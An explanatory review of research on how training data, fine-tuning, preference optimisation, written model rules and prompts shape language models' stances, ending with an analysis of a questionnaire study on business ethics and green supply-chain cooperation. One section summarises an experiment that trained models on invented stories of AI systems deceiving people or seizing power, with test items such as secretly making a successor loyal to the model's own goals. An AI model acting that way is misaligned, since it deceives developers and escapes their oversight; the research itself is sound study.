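Waight and colleagues tested this on 37 other countries, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its national language. Models were more favourable to a country in its own language mainly where there was little press freedom. For the countries with the most press freedom, models were about equally favourable in both languages, or less favourable in the local one. If the cause were a general tendency to write well of one's own country, models should have been more favourable in the local language for every country. Countries with a controlled press differ from others in many ways, so this is still only a correlation. The researchers accept that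 each of their studies has other possible explanations, and base their conclusion on the studies taken together.

### Removing text as well as adding it

Adding text to a training corpus shows what effect more of it would have. The claim that business writing made models favour sustainability is about text already in the corpus, so the direct way to test it is to remove that text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) both added and removed text on a different subject, the behaviour of AI systems. The web has a great deal of fiction and research about AI systems that deceive people or seize power, and the researchers wanted to know whether training on it makes a model more likely to choose such actions.

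The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, on 500 billion tokens of web text and a further 50 billion in midtraining. The baseline model was trained on ordinary text. For another model, they used a keyword list to remove most text about AI, around 9% of the total, and repeated other documents to replace it.

They also trained models on ordinary text plus invented documents, such as news articles, research papers and film summaries, in which an AI system faces a difficult choice. The AI system chooses badly in one set of documents and well in the other. Each set made up about 1% of the training text. Judging by how much the keyword filter removed, that was roughly a tenth of the training text about AI, and it was presumably a much larger share of the text about AI systems in dilemmas.

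The test had 4,174 questions, each with a harmful option and an acceptable one. One question asks the model to design its successor, and the model can either follow its developers' goals or secretly make the successor loyal to the model's own goals. The researchers had written documents about similar situations for 2,671 of the questions, with an average of about 2,800 good and 2,800 bad examples for each. They wrote none for the other 1,503, to see whether any change would carry over to those questions.

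The table shows how often the models chose the harmful option before and after post-training. "Matched" questions have corresponding invented documents. The post-training figures are for models prompted with "You are an AI assistant".

| Text about AI | Matched, before | Unmatched, before | Matched, after | Unmatched, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text (baseline) | 45% | 40% | 41% | 39% |
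| Most AI text removed | 31% | 22% | 31% | 26% |
| Good examples added throughout | 9% | 6% | 12% | 10% |
| Bad examples added throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Bad examples added in midtraining only | 67% | 60% | 47% | 41% |
| Bad examples added at the very end | 74% | 68% | 48% | 43% |

Removing text about AI from the training data reduced harmful choices from 45% to 31%, which suggests that ordinary writing about AI had made the baseline worse. The gap may be somewhat exaggerated, because the baseline was more likely than the other models to pick an option based on its position in the list. The researchers averaged over both orders, so this bias pulls a model's score towards 50%, whatever it has learned about AI.

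Adding good examples had a much larger effect than removal, and the effect carried over almost fully to the unmatched questions. The effect of bad examples depended on when they appeared in training. Spread throughout training, they raised harmful choices by only six points on matched questions and made no real difference on unmatched ones. When the researchers instead made them half the text in a final stage of training, the rate rose to 74%, although that model had trained on only about a tenth as many invented tokens. Most of this increase carried over to the unmatched questions.

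### More bad examples, better behaviour

Two of these results are hard to explain if a model simply mirrors its text. One model saw bad examples only in midtraining, while another saw them throughout training. Both received the same mix of invented documents in midtraining, and the second had already trained on 5 billion additional tokens of bad examples. Yet the second model chose the harmful option less often, 51% of the time compared with 67% for the first. Tice and colleagues have no clear explanation for this.

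All the models then went through the same post-training, which used 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. The model with good examples kept its advantage, and the models that saw bad examples late stayed worse than the baseline. But the model that had seen bad examples throughout pretraining now chose the harmful option 27% of the time, compared with 41% for the baseline. It also did better than the model that had seen very little about AI. This was also true on the unmatched questions and with all four instructions the researchers tried.

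Tice and colleagues suggest that exposure to a lot of bad behaviour early in training may lead a model to represent that behaviour more clearly, making it easier to suppress in post-training. This is plausible, but they did not test it directly. They also trained only one model of each kind, so they can't say how much the results would vary between training runs. The models were small, and the questions offered only two options.

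The researchers separately tried adding stories with admirable AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* in which the hero has a loyal AI companion. The stories had much less effect than the invented documents used at the same stage, even though they came to about 880 million tokens and the invented documents to about 500 million. One possible reason is that most of a story is about things other than the AI character. Another is that the invented documents closely resembled the test questions, which the researchers think may be the main reason they worked so well. The invented documents made little difference to the models' scores on a general personality test.

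### Economics, office policies and sports teams

In the experiment closest to business writing, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, 2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on questions and answers about economics that leaned left or right but were factually defensible. The model's answers then shifted in the same political direction on other subjects, including the environment and criminal justice. The researchers found the same effect with data on workplace policies and practical finance.

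If pretraining works this way too, a model could learn to support environmental policy from text that never mentions the environment. Removing every sustainability report from a corpus might then have little effect, because text about economics or employment would still lead the model toward that support. But Graham and colleagues used a small, carefully chosen set of examples that all leaned one way, whereas a pretraining corpus contains opposing views that could partly cancel out.

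It is also hard to predict how opinions will spread from one subject to another. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, fine-tuned one version of a model to prefer coastal sports teams and another to prefer Southern ones. Terry expected the coastal version to become more liberal and the Southern version more conservative. Both versions' political answers moved far from the original model's, but they were usually similar to each other, with no clear lean either way. Much of the change must therefore have come from something the two versions shared, such as being fine-tuned on sports preferences at all.

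### From state news to company reports

Waight and colleagues write that their argument applies to any large institution that can make a lot of text easily available, such as a company, but they did not test companies. The one other case they examined was public health advice on vaccination schedules, where they found signs of a similar influence.

They expect an institution to have the most influence when it produces a lot of a particular kind of content, words its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is rare in training data and used mainly in one country. Corporate sustainability writing might meet the first two conditions, but in English it fails the third, because it competes with news, blogs, academic work and campaign material. Companies also have no power comparable to the Chinese government's censorship, which removes critics' writing from the corpus.

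Even so, these experiments weaken one objection to the business-writing explanation, that company text makes up too little of a corpus to matter. A small amount of text can change a model's answers if it is concentrated on a subject the model has seen little else about. How far this applies to company reports is uncertain. Waight and colleagues and Tice and colleagues both used models that were small or old by current standards, and chose or wrote text with a strong slant. A typical annual report has pages of accounts and legal notices around its statements about the environment, so in that respect it may be more like the AI stories, which had little effect, than the invented documents about dilemmas.

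None of these researchers trained a model on company reports. A direct test could follow the design Tice and colleagues used when they removed text about AI. Researchers would remove company writing about sustainability from a corpus, replace it with unrelated text, train a model from scratch and give it the questions Ontrup and colleagues used. They would also train a comparison model on a corpus with the same amount of news and campaign writing on the same subjects removed instead. If support for environmental cooperation fell much further in the model without company text, that would be good evidence for the business-writing explanation. They would have to test both models before and after post-training, since the effect of the bad examples about AI reversed between those two points.

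## How far do later stages of training alter those stances?

Suppose a base model has learned from its pretraining text to support supplier audits in 80% of its answers. Its developers can change that figure without adding any business writing. They might fine-tune it on example answers that recommend audits or decline to take a side. People who rate its answers, or a reward model trained on their ratings, might give higher scores to answers that mention the environment. The developers might also train the model to follow a written rule against volunteering political opinions. After training, whoever deploys the model can add instructions to every conversation, for example that it works for a mining company and should speak well of mining.

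Researchers have measured how example answers and ratings affect open models. Most of the evidence on written rules comes from what the companies publish.

### Example answers

Bhatia and colleagues tracked stances through post-training by saving and testing copies of each model along the way. They fine-tuned four small base models, two from Meta's Llama 3 family and two from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family, on one of two datasets. WildChat supplied about 256,000 examples from real conversations between people and chatbots. Alpaca supplied about 47,000 examples that OpenAI's text-davinci-003 had generated from 175 written by people.

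The test had 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics, including climate action, immigration and labour rights. The researchers adapted them from what people in 75 countries had asked chatbots. Each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer was supportive, neutral or opposed. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92%.

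They then calculated how much the average probability of each stance changed during a stage of training, and how soon it came close to its highest or lowest point. Fine-tuning the smaller Llama model on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, and that probability was already near its peak after 9% of the training steps. Fine-tuning the same base model on Alpaca raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 0.01, but raised that of a supportive answer by 0.15.

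The datasets differ in the same way. Among the examples related to the test topics, 72.3% of those in WildChat were neutral, while 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. The researchers examined 500 of the neutral WildChat examples and found that 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced discussions. They traced the refusals to GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model that answered the users. OpenAI's decisions about what GPT-3.5 should avoid therefore affected models made by Meta and Alibaba, through data that most developers use simply to teach a model to follow instructions.

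Training on WildChat and Alpaca mainly changed how often a model took a side, and had much less effect on which side it took. This is compatible with Ceron and colleagues' finding that base models already leaned the same way as their post-trained versions. Their stance score leaves out neutral answers, so a model could become far more willing to give an opinion without changing the direction of its score.

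Alpaca's supportive answers may also reflect agreement bias, a tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Bhatia and colleagues note that earlier research found this tendency in example answers written by language models. A model that learned this bias would give high ratings to environmental cooperation in a questionnaire, but also to many other proposals.

### Why ordinary preference data changed less

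Bhatia and colleagues next applied preference optimisation to the fine-tuned models, using two popular datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, each with about 61,000 pairs of answers. They compared PPO, which first trains a reward model, with DPO and SimPO, which learn directly from the pairs. They conclude that this stage caused little or no change in stance.

That claim is too strong for climate action. Training on UltraFeedback raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.20 with PPO and 0.27 with SimPO, but by only 0.01 with DPO. The first two increases are larger than the 0.15 rise in support for immigration that the researchers attribute to fine-tuning on Alpaca. On abortion, support rose by at most 0.11 with any method.

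Their explanation for the generally small changes is that the two answers in a pair usually took nearly the same stance and differed in length, tone or style. They call the difference in stance the value gap. A simple model of ratings shows why it matters. The standard formula for the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

$$P(A \text{ preferred})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}},$$

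where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards for the two answers. Suppose the reward for an answer about supplier audits is $r=vs+wc$. Here $s$ is 1 if the answer supports audits and 0 if it opposes them, $c$ measures how clear it is, and $v$ and $w$ are the weights raters give to stance and clarity. If both answers support audits, then

$$r_A-r_B=w(c_A-c_B).$$

The stance term cancels out, so such pairs contain no information about $v$, however many there are. Training on them teaches the model to be clearer but does not push it to become more or less supportive of audits. If A supports audits and B opposes them, the difference is $v+w(c_A-c_B)$, and the raters' choices then depend on their view of audits.

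Stance can still change indirectly. A refusal counts as neutral, and raters looking for helpful answers may score refusals lower. Training would then push a model towards whichever side it usually takes when it does answer. This explanation would fit the climate results, where the probability of a neutral answer fell by 0.18 with PPO and 0.24 with SimPO, but the researchers did not test it.

### Preference data with a wide gap

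To test the effect of a wide value gap, Bhatia and colleagues had another Qwen model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. They marked the supporting answers as better in one version of the dataset and the opposing answers as better in the other. The table shows how much the probability of the favoured stance changed for the smaller Llama model, which they had already fine-tuned on WildChat.

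| Topic | Method | Change in support when pairs favour support | Change in opposition when pairs favour opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate action | PPO | +0.05 | +0.04 |
| Climate action | DPO | +0.44 | +0.57 |
| Climate action | SimPO | +0.24 | +0.02 |
| Progressive economic and social policy | PPO | −0.02 | +0.06 |
| Progressive economic and social policy | DPO | +0.77 | +0.63 |
| Progressive economic and social policy | SimPO | +0.34 | +0.01 |

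With DPO, preference data could override what the model had learned earlier. Training it to oppose climate action reduced the probability of support by 0.40 and raised the probability of opposition by 0.57, making opposition the model's most common stance. In the smaller Qwen model, support fell by almost as much, 0.37, but most of that shifted to neutrality, and opposition rose by only 0.08.

The researchers attribute the differences between methods to the formulas the methods use. PPO penalises a model for moving away from its starting point, and SimPO has little further effect once the preferred answer is ahead by a set margin. But they also set the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, 20 times higher for DPO than for the other two, and this may explain some of DPO's larger effect.

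PPO may not always preserve stances, either. The researchers report that PPO raised opposition to climate action by 0.42 in a Llama model fine-tuned on Alpaca. However, they list the same changes for a Qwen model, probably because of a copying error, so it is unclear which model these figures describe.

All four models were small, and commercial developers do not have to rely on public preference data. A company with a policy on how its assistant should discuss climate change could write pairs in which one answer follows the policy and the other breaks it. The answers in each pair would then express very different values on the subjects the company cares about. Outsiders looking only at public datasets would not see these pairs.

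### The opinions of reward models

Any preference a reward model has for one opinion can affect the assistant it helps to train. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, examined seven open reward models, mostly in 2024. Elle had each model score every possible answer to questions from US opinion polls, then converted the scores into percentages. For example, scores of 1.0 and 0.5 for two answers would become 62% and 38%. Elle compared these percentages with the answers of 60 demographic groups on 493 questions.

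Some reward models were much closer to people in general than others, but ranking the groups by their closeness to each model gave fairly similar orders, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. On the whole, the models were closest to people from the American South with less formal education. Asking a reward model to answer as a member of a particular group made little difference.

This does not match what Santurkar and colleagues found in finished assistants. According to *Personality testing of large language models*, the models they studied leaned towards the views of more liberal, educated and wealthy Americans, especially after training on human feedback. Reward models like the ones Elle studied would not be an obvious source of that lean.

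The two studies used different models, though, and a reward model normally scores whole answers rather than single survey options. The way Elle converted scores to percentages could also affect the ranking. If a reward model gives every option a similar score, the percentages come out nearly even, and the model will look most like whichever group is most divided. Elle did not train any assistants with these reward models, so it is unknown how much the reward models' opinions would carry over to an assistant.

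Developers usually make a reward model by adapting a pretrained language model, and two of the seven came from Pythia, the family of models trained on The Pile. A reward model's preference for environmental answers could therefore come from web text in its pretraining data, even if the assistant's own pretraining text was more balanced.

### Different companies, different models

If developers' choices matter, models from different companies should differ even when they answer in the same language. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 models from the United States, China, Russia, Europe and the Middle East. The researchers asked each model to describe 3,991 political figures, in a prompt that didn't mention opinions. They then gave each description back to the same model in a new conversation and asked it to rate how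 favourable the description was on a five-point scale.

The researchers did this in late 2024, in as many of the six official languages of the United Nations as each model supported. They also labelled each figure with the causes that person was known to support or oppose, so they could compare, for instance, how favourably different models described environmentalists.

Western models were relatively favourable to figures associated with equality, human rights and minority groups. The people rated much higher by American models answering in English than by Chinese models answering in Chinese were mostly Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists.

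Models from the same country also differed, including on sustainability. In English, Google's Gemini was more favourable than other American models to figures associated with inclusion, equality and sustainability. Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, was relatively favourable to those associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. Among Chinese models answering in Chinese, Alibaba's Qwen favoured figures linked to sustainability more than the others did, while Baidu's Wenxiaoyan favoured those linked to central planning.

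Training text could explain much of this. YandexGPT supports only Russian and English, so Russian writing probably makes up a larger share of its corpus than of Claude's. The gap between Gemini and Grok is harder to explain this way, because Google and xAI had access to much the same English web. But each company selects and filters its own pretraining text, so that gap need not come from post-training. Buyl and colleagues list text selection, fine-tuning and human feedback among the design choices that may matter. They did not try to identify the causes, because most of the companies disclose too little about how they built their models.

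The title also overstates the findings of the study, which never measured the creators' own views. Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, was more cautious in an interview for *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026). He said the models' views match what people commonly perceive their creators' views to be, and that each effect may be fairly small on its own. The comparisons are also relative, so Gemini could be more favourable to environmentalists than other American models even if all of them were favourable.

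Customers and governments may in turn influence a company's choices. In July 2025, the US government ordered that AI systems sold to it be free from "top-down ideological bias". Humphreys (2025), in *It's Silly to Expect AI Will Be Shorn of Human Bias*, points out that in the same order the government told developers how models should treat diversity programmes.

### Written rules

OpenAI publishes its rules for its models in a document called the Model Spec. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI updated the document on 18 August 2026, mainly to clarify how models should deal with teenagers and false premises. The rules have five levels of authority: root, system, developer, user and guideline. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with more authority.

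OpenAI's Model Spec makes objectivity the default on contested political questions. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by thezvi, lists "Assume an objective point of view" and "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum" among the user-level rules in the February 2025 version. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that users can override objectivity only with an explicit instruction. The company also promises not to use hidden instructions to make ChatGPT less objective.

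Rules about harm are stricter, and neither users nor developers can override the most important ones. OpenAI says these are mostly prohibitions meant to stop models from contributing to catastrophic risks or direct physical harm, breaking laws, or undermining the chain of command. A supplier's legal emissions do not clearly fall under any of these. OpenAI also says that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, which it does not want models to pursue on their own initiative.

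In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. Under OpenAI's rules, the model should provide the plan without insisting that the user first justify the business ethically. A model trained on many examples like this might become less inclined to raise environmental objections when asked for business advice.

Taken literally, these rules give a model little reason to score environmental cooperation close to 7 out of 7. If anything, the objectivity rule should pull its answers on contested questions towards the middle. But a survey that requires a number is an explicit request for a position, and a model might treat cooperation to reduce pollution as uncontroversial. The rules about harm could also have a broader effect than their wording implies, because a model trained on thousands of examples of protecting people from danger might become more likely to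 agree with any statement about preventing harm, including harm from pollution. This is a conjecture, but it is plausible given Graham and colleagues' finding that training on economics changed a model's answers about the environment.

Models also don't always behave as their written rules require. OpenAI says that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, and that training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with it. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a set of tests that the company has published to measure how well models follow the spec. Other developers have their own rules, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Two assistants could therefore learn from similar web text and still differ in how readily they give opinions.

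### Instructions in the conversation

OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced the February 2025 version, describes most of the spec as guidelines that users and developers can override. The same model may therefore sound different in a bank's customer service chat than in a campaign group's app. Some products also remember facts about the user, which can affect answers even when the current question doesn't hint at the user's politics.

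*LLMs are ideological chameleons* tested models with questions about Brazilian politics. Their answers moved to the left when the prompt described the user as left-leaning and to the right when it described the user as right-leaning. The researchers gave these shifts more weight than the models' default positions because they could not be sure that the midpoint of their scale was politically neutral. A questionnaire given without a description of the user measures only the default positions.

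### Working back from an answer to the text

Suppose a finished assistant supports supplier audits in 95% of its answers, which is odds of 19 to 1. Under Dierking and colleagues' formula for preference optimisation, if the model's earlier odds matched the corpus, all of these histories would lead to the same 95%:

| Documents for / against in the corpus | Odds before preference optimisation | Factor from the rewards | Final odds |
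|---|---|---|---|
| 80 / 20 | 4 | 4.75 | 19 |
| 50 / 50 | 1 | 19 | 19 |
| 20 / 80 | 0.25 | 76 | 19 |

A researcher who sees only the final answers cannot tell these cases apart, and asking more assistants does not necessarily help. If models from five companies all favour environmental cooperation, they may have learned that view from the same web pages. They may also agree because developers fine-tune models on one another's answers, as the WildChat and Alpaca examples show, or because the companies' raters have similar tastes.

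Other kinds of output reveal more about the training text. Waight and colleagues' phrase-completion test could indicate whether an assistant was trained on company reports. The gap they found between Chinese and English answers is also informative, because post-training that simply made answers more positive should affect both languages.

The most direct way to separate the effects of the training stages is to put the same questions to the base model and to copies saved throughout post-training. If a lean towards environmental cooperation appears only after fine-tuning, the example answers used in that stage are the first place to look for the cause. Researchers can make this comparison with open models such as Olmo, but for most commercial assistants only the developer has the earlier versions.

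## What do models answer when asked about responsible business?

Ontrup and colleagues tested only finished assistants. In August 2025 they gave two questionnaires to GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B, Mistral 7B from the French company Mistral AI, and DeepSeek V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. All five are now old, and the researchers warned that their findings might not hold for later models.

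Business researchers originally wrote both questionnaires for people to answer. One has 13 statements about ethics and social responsibility in companies, with nine possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The other has eight statements about working with suppliers and customers on environmental problems, with seven possible answers. Each model completed each questionnaire 100 times. The answers were then converted to numbers, with higher numbers for stronger agreement.

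Managers originally used the green questionnaire to report what their companies did, with statements such as "we are working together to reduce environmental impact". A model has no company, so Ontrup and colleagues reworded the statements, for example to "It is important to work together". The answers are now judgements rather than reports of fact, so managers' scores from earlier surveys don't provide a human baseline for the new version.

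### High scores and one disagreement

The table gives each model's average ratings. The first three columns each cover a single statement from the ethics questionnaire, and the last two each average four statements.

| Model | Profit and social responsibility can be compatible (1–9) | Ethics is the most important thing (1–9) | If stockholders are unhappy, nothing else matters (1–9) | Green cooperation with suppliers (1–7) | Green cooperation with customers (1–7) |
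|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.02 | 7.33 | 2.69 | 6.73 | 6.44 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.86 | 6.82 | 1.81 | 6.98 | 6.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.00 | 8.69 | 6.96 | 5.68 | 5.44 |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 8.83 | 9.00 | 7.43 | 5.85 | 5.77 |
| Mistral 7B | 7.12 | 7.03 | 2.86 | 6.01 | 6.00 |

Every model agreed that profit and responsibility can go together, that ethics comes first, and that green cooperation is important. They differed only on the statement about stockholders. Claude, GPT-4o and Mistral disagreed with it, while DeepSeek and LLaMA agreed.

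The answers hardly varied between runs. LLaMA gave the statement about ethics the top rating in all 100 runs. Claude's ratings for suppliers had a standard deviation of only 0.07, which would result if Claude strongly agreed with all four statements in 92 runs and rated one statement one step lower in each of the other eight.

Every pair of models differed significantly on both green scales. Ontrup and colleagues say this is probably because the answers varied little and there were many runs, which makes even small gaps statistically significant, and they caution against making too much of the differences. They put more weight on the high ratings from all five models, which they attribute to business writing about sustainability. However, Jang and colleagues found that a post-trained model can repeat one answer indefinitely, so 100 runs of one model amount in practice to one respondent, and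 the study has five.

Two surveys of people help show which of the ratings are unusual. Fitzpatrick and Cheng gave the ethics questionnaire to 185 American and 48 Hong Kong students for *An investigation of United States and Hong Kong business students’ perceptions*. Singhapakdi, Kraft and colleagues (1995) sent an early version to American marketing professionals and analysed 442 replies for *The Perceived Importance of Ethics and Social Responsibility on Organizational Effectiveness*.

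The American students averaged 7.34 on the statement that profit and responsibility can be compatible, and the marketers averaged 8.39, higher than four of the five models. The models' agreement with this statement is therefore not evidence of a bias peculiar to them. On the statement about stockholders, the marketers averaged about 2.9, close to GPT-4o and Mistral, and the American students averaged 4.04. The answers from LLaMA and DeepSeek look odd next to the human ones. However, fewer than a quarter of the marketers who received the survey returned it, and those interested in ethics may have been more likely to reply.

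A model that rejects the stockholder statement may also still support shareholder primacy. Ontrup and colleagues suggest that rejecting it may indicate a bias towards the stakeholder view, that a company also owes something to workers, customers, suppliers and the public. But the economist Milton Friedman, a famous defender of shareholder primacy, would have had to reject the statement's claim that nothing else matters. In a 1970 passage that Fitzpatrick and Cheng quote, he wrote that managers should generally make as much money as possible while keeping to the law and to ethical custom.

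The green statements are so mild that a manager devoted to profit could agree with most of them, and none mentions a cost. A near-perfect score shows that a model approves of environmental cooperation, but it does not show what the model would recommend if the greener supplier charged 10% more.

### Agreeing with opposite statements

LLaMA always gave a 9 to the statement "Being ethical and socially responsible is the most important thing a firm can do". It also gave an average of 7.43 to the statement that nothing else matters if the stockholders are unhappy. A company can't easily put ethics first and also disregard it whenever its stockholders are unhappy. DeepSeek's answers conflict in the same way.

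Ontrup and colleagues interpret the agreement with the stockholder statement as a sign of a more traditional, shareholder-focused outlook. That interpretation fits poorly with the two models' ratings for ethics, which were the highest of the five. Agreement bias would explain both answers.

A rough check is to average the ratings for the two statements. A respondent who rejects one as firmly as they accept the other will average 5, the midpoint of the scale, whichever side they take. A respondent who tends to agree with everything will average above 5.

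| Respondent | Ethics is the most important thing | Nothing matters but stockholders | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 | 9.00 | 7.43 | 8.2 | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.69 | 6.96 | 7.8 | 1.7 |
| American students | 6.76 | 4.04 | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4o | 7.33 | 2.69 | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 7.03 | 2.86 | 4.9 | 4.2 |
| Hong Kong students | 5.96 | 3.75 | 4.9 | 2.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.82 | 1.81 | 4.3 | 5.0 |

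The two statements are not exact opposites, so an average slightly above or below 5 means little, but the averages for LLaMA and DeepSeek are about three points above it. A tendency to agree raises both ratings, so the gap between them better shows what a respondent favours. By this measure, LLaMA and DeepSeek leaned towards ethics less than the students did, and the other three models leaned towards it considerably more. LLaMA's gap might have been wider if the scale had gone above 9.

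The green questionnaire doesn't allow this check, because all eight statements favour cooperation. Four concern suppliers and cover a shared understanding of environmental responsibilities, working together to reduce harm, joint planning and joint decisions. The other four cover the same topics for customers.

Even so, agreement bias can't explain the whole pattern. LLaMA and DeepSeek, the two models that seem to have it, gave the lowest green ratings. GPT-4o and Claude gave the highest and readily rejected the statement about stockholders, so their support for green cooperation probably reflects what the statements say. It is hard to tell whether the same is true of LLaMA and DeepSeek.

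Adding a few statements against cooperation, such as "Joint environmental planning with suppliers wastes managers' time", would settle the matter. The ethics questionnaire already has five statements that put profit, survival or efficiency ahead of ethics, but Ontrup and colleagues report the average rating for only one. They have published their data, so other researchers could examine the other four without rerunning the models.

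### What the instructions removed

The researchers asked the models how well each statement "describes you or your opinions" and told them to reply with only one of the listed answers, without explanations, apologies or disclaimers. They also told the models not to write negative sentences about the prompt or use certain words, including "cannot", "unable", "however" and "important".

The same four researchers had used very similar rules in an earlier study, Bush, Aksoy and colleagues (2025), in *Choosing a Model, Shaping a Future*. Its appendix describes how they arrived at them through four versions of the prompt:

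| Version | What the researchers asked for | What the models did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A number only | Often added an explanation, or gave a number outside the scale |
| 2 | A verbal label such as "agree" | Gave cleaner answers, but frequently added explanations or disclaimers about being an AI |
| 3 | A label, with no elaboration or apology | Gave fewer disclaimers, but sometimes hedged or said they could not answer |
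| 4 | A label, with the full list of bans | Gave a plain label consistently |

The final version made the models easy to compare, but it also eliminated hedges and refusals, which were information about the models' stances. Suppose that a model allowed to decline would do so in 60 runs out of 100, agree in 35 and disagree in 5. If the instructions force a choice in every run, the 60 refusals might all turn into agreement, and the final score would not show that the model would usually have declined to take a side.

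Forced-choice questions can make it harder to trace a model's stance to its source. Bhatia and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning mainly changed how often a model took a side. A forced choice hides that difference, so two models that take sides at very different rates in conversation could receive the same score.

The ban on negative sentences may also have raised the ratings. The earlier study banned negative sentences "on the subject of the prompt", and a model might count "disagree" as one. Ontrup and colleagues banned only negative sentences about the prompt itself. Claude still disagreed strongly with the stockholder statement, so the rule did not prevent all disagreement. But neither study compares a model's ratings with and without the rules, so their effect on the scores is unknown.

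Bush and colleagues accept that answers in the models' own words might show different patterns, or even contradict the ones they found. They also say that a model might be repeating survey answers it memorised in training. The ethics questionnaire has been in use since the 1990s, and papers like Fitzpatrick and Cheng's give both the statements and people's average ratings, so a model could have learned the typical answers from such papers.

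### Do the statements measure one thing?

A questionnaire with several statements on one subject is useful only if the answers to them go together. The usual measure of this is Cronbach's alpha. For $k$ statements it is

$$\alpha=\frac{k}{k-1}\left(1-\frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_{\text{total}}^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the ratings for statement $i$ and $\sigma_{\text{total}}^2$ is the variance of respondents' total scores. If two statements with equal variance always rise and fall together, the total varies four times as much as either one, and alpha is 1. If they are unrelated, the total varies only twice as much, and alpha is 0. It is negative when they tend to move in opposite directions. Researchers usually look for 0.7 or more.

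The ethics questionnaire has three parts: long-term gains, short-term gains, and how responsibility relates to profit. Ontrup and colleagues calculated alpha for the models on each part, first without a role prompt and then with each of four role prompts that described a company's culture.

| | Ethics: profit | Ethics: long term | Ethics: short term | Green: suppliers | Green: customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
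| No role | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Clan culture | 0.68 | 0.53 | – | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| Adhocracy culture | 0.46 | 0.19 | – | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Market culture | 0.23 | −0.08 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.83 |
| Hierarchy culture | 0.03 | −0.56 | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.26 |

The three parts of the ethics questionnaire performed poorly, especially when the models were given roles. The answers also did not group into the three parts as the questionnaire's designers intended. Ontrup and colleagues therefore reported one statement from each part, the one most closely related to the rest, instead of total scores. The study's findings on ethics and stockholders all depend on these three statements, and the researchers list this as a limitation.

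They consider two explanations. Models may handle these ideas differently from people, so a questionnaire that works for people may not work for models. Or the questionnaire may be flawed, since at least one study of people also failed to find the three parts. They think the first explanation is more likely because other studies of people did find them. Agreement bias could also explain the result. If some models agree with both a statement and its opposite, answers that should move in opposite directions will not.

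The green questionnaire did much better without roles, and its statements grouped into suppliers and customers as intended. Its alpha values of 0.82 are higher than the 0.70 and 0.64 from an earlier survey of managers. They are less reassuring than they look because, judging by the reported averages and standard deviations, about 84% of the variance in the supplier ratings was between models and only 16% was between runs of the same model. The high alpha therefore mostly means that models that rated one statement higher than other models did also rated the rest higher. A model could do this just by habitually choosing "strongly agree" where another chooses "agree".

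A low alpha can also be misleading. With the clan role, the models valued green cooperation highly. If nearly all their ratings were close to the maximum, there was little variation except noise, and alpha would be low even if the models agreed with every statement.

### Four company cultures

The role prompts described each model as an employee of an organisation with a certain culture. The cultures came from a standard framework that sorts organisations by whether they value flexibility or stability, and whether they focus on their own people or on the outside world.

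| Culture | Orientation | Values listed in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Clan | Flexible, internal | Cooperation, involvement, teamwork, trust, care for employees |
| Adhocracy | Flexible, external | Innovation, empowerment, autonomy, risk-taking, creativity |
| Market | Stable, external | Achievement, performance, work pressure, recognition, goals |
| Hierarchy | Stable, internal | Structure, role clarity, ethical aspects, safety, control |

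The ratings had been fairly uniform, but they varied more when the models were given roles. Agreement that profit and responsibility can be compatible was highest with the clan role and lowest with the market role. The models also rated green cooperation higher in a clan culture than in a market culture. The roles affected LLaMA's ratings most strongly on this subject, with high ratings for clan and hierarchy and much lower ones for adhocracy and market.

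The culture the researchers assigned seems to have affected the ratings more than the choice of model did. In their test of the supplier ratings, the statistic for culture was 3,485, about 13 times the 277 for model. For the customer ratings, the ratio was about 20. *Greener Than Humans?* (2026), which compares 31 models with German survey respondents, also reports that assigned roles changed the models' answers.

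Ontrup and colleagues point out that the results partly match research on real companies, which has linked clan and adhocracy cultures to greener supply chains and found no relation for market cultures. But the wording of the prompts could explain much of the effect more simply. In the clan prompt, the researchers told the model that its answers should reflect a culture that values cooperation, and they then asked it whether cooperation is important. None of the four prompts mentions the environment. A model given the market prompt may have rated cooperation of any kind as less important without becoming less favourable to sustainability. The researchers could check this by asking the same models about working with suppliers on something unrelated to the environment, such as delivery times.

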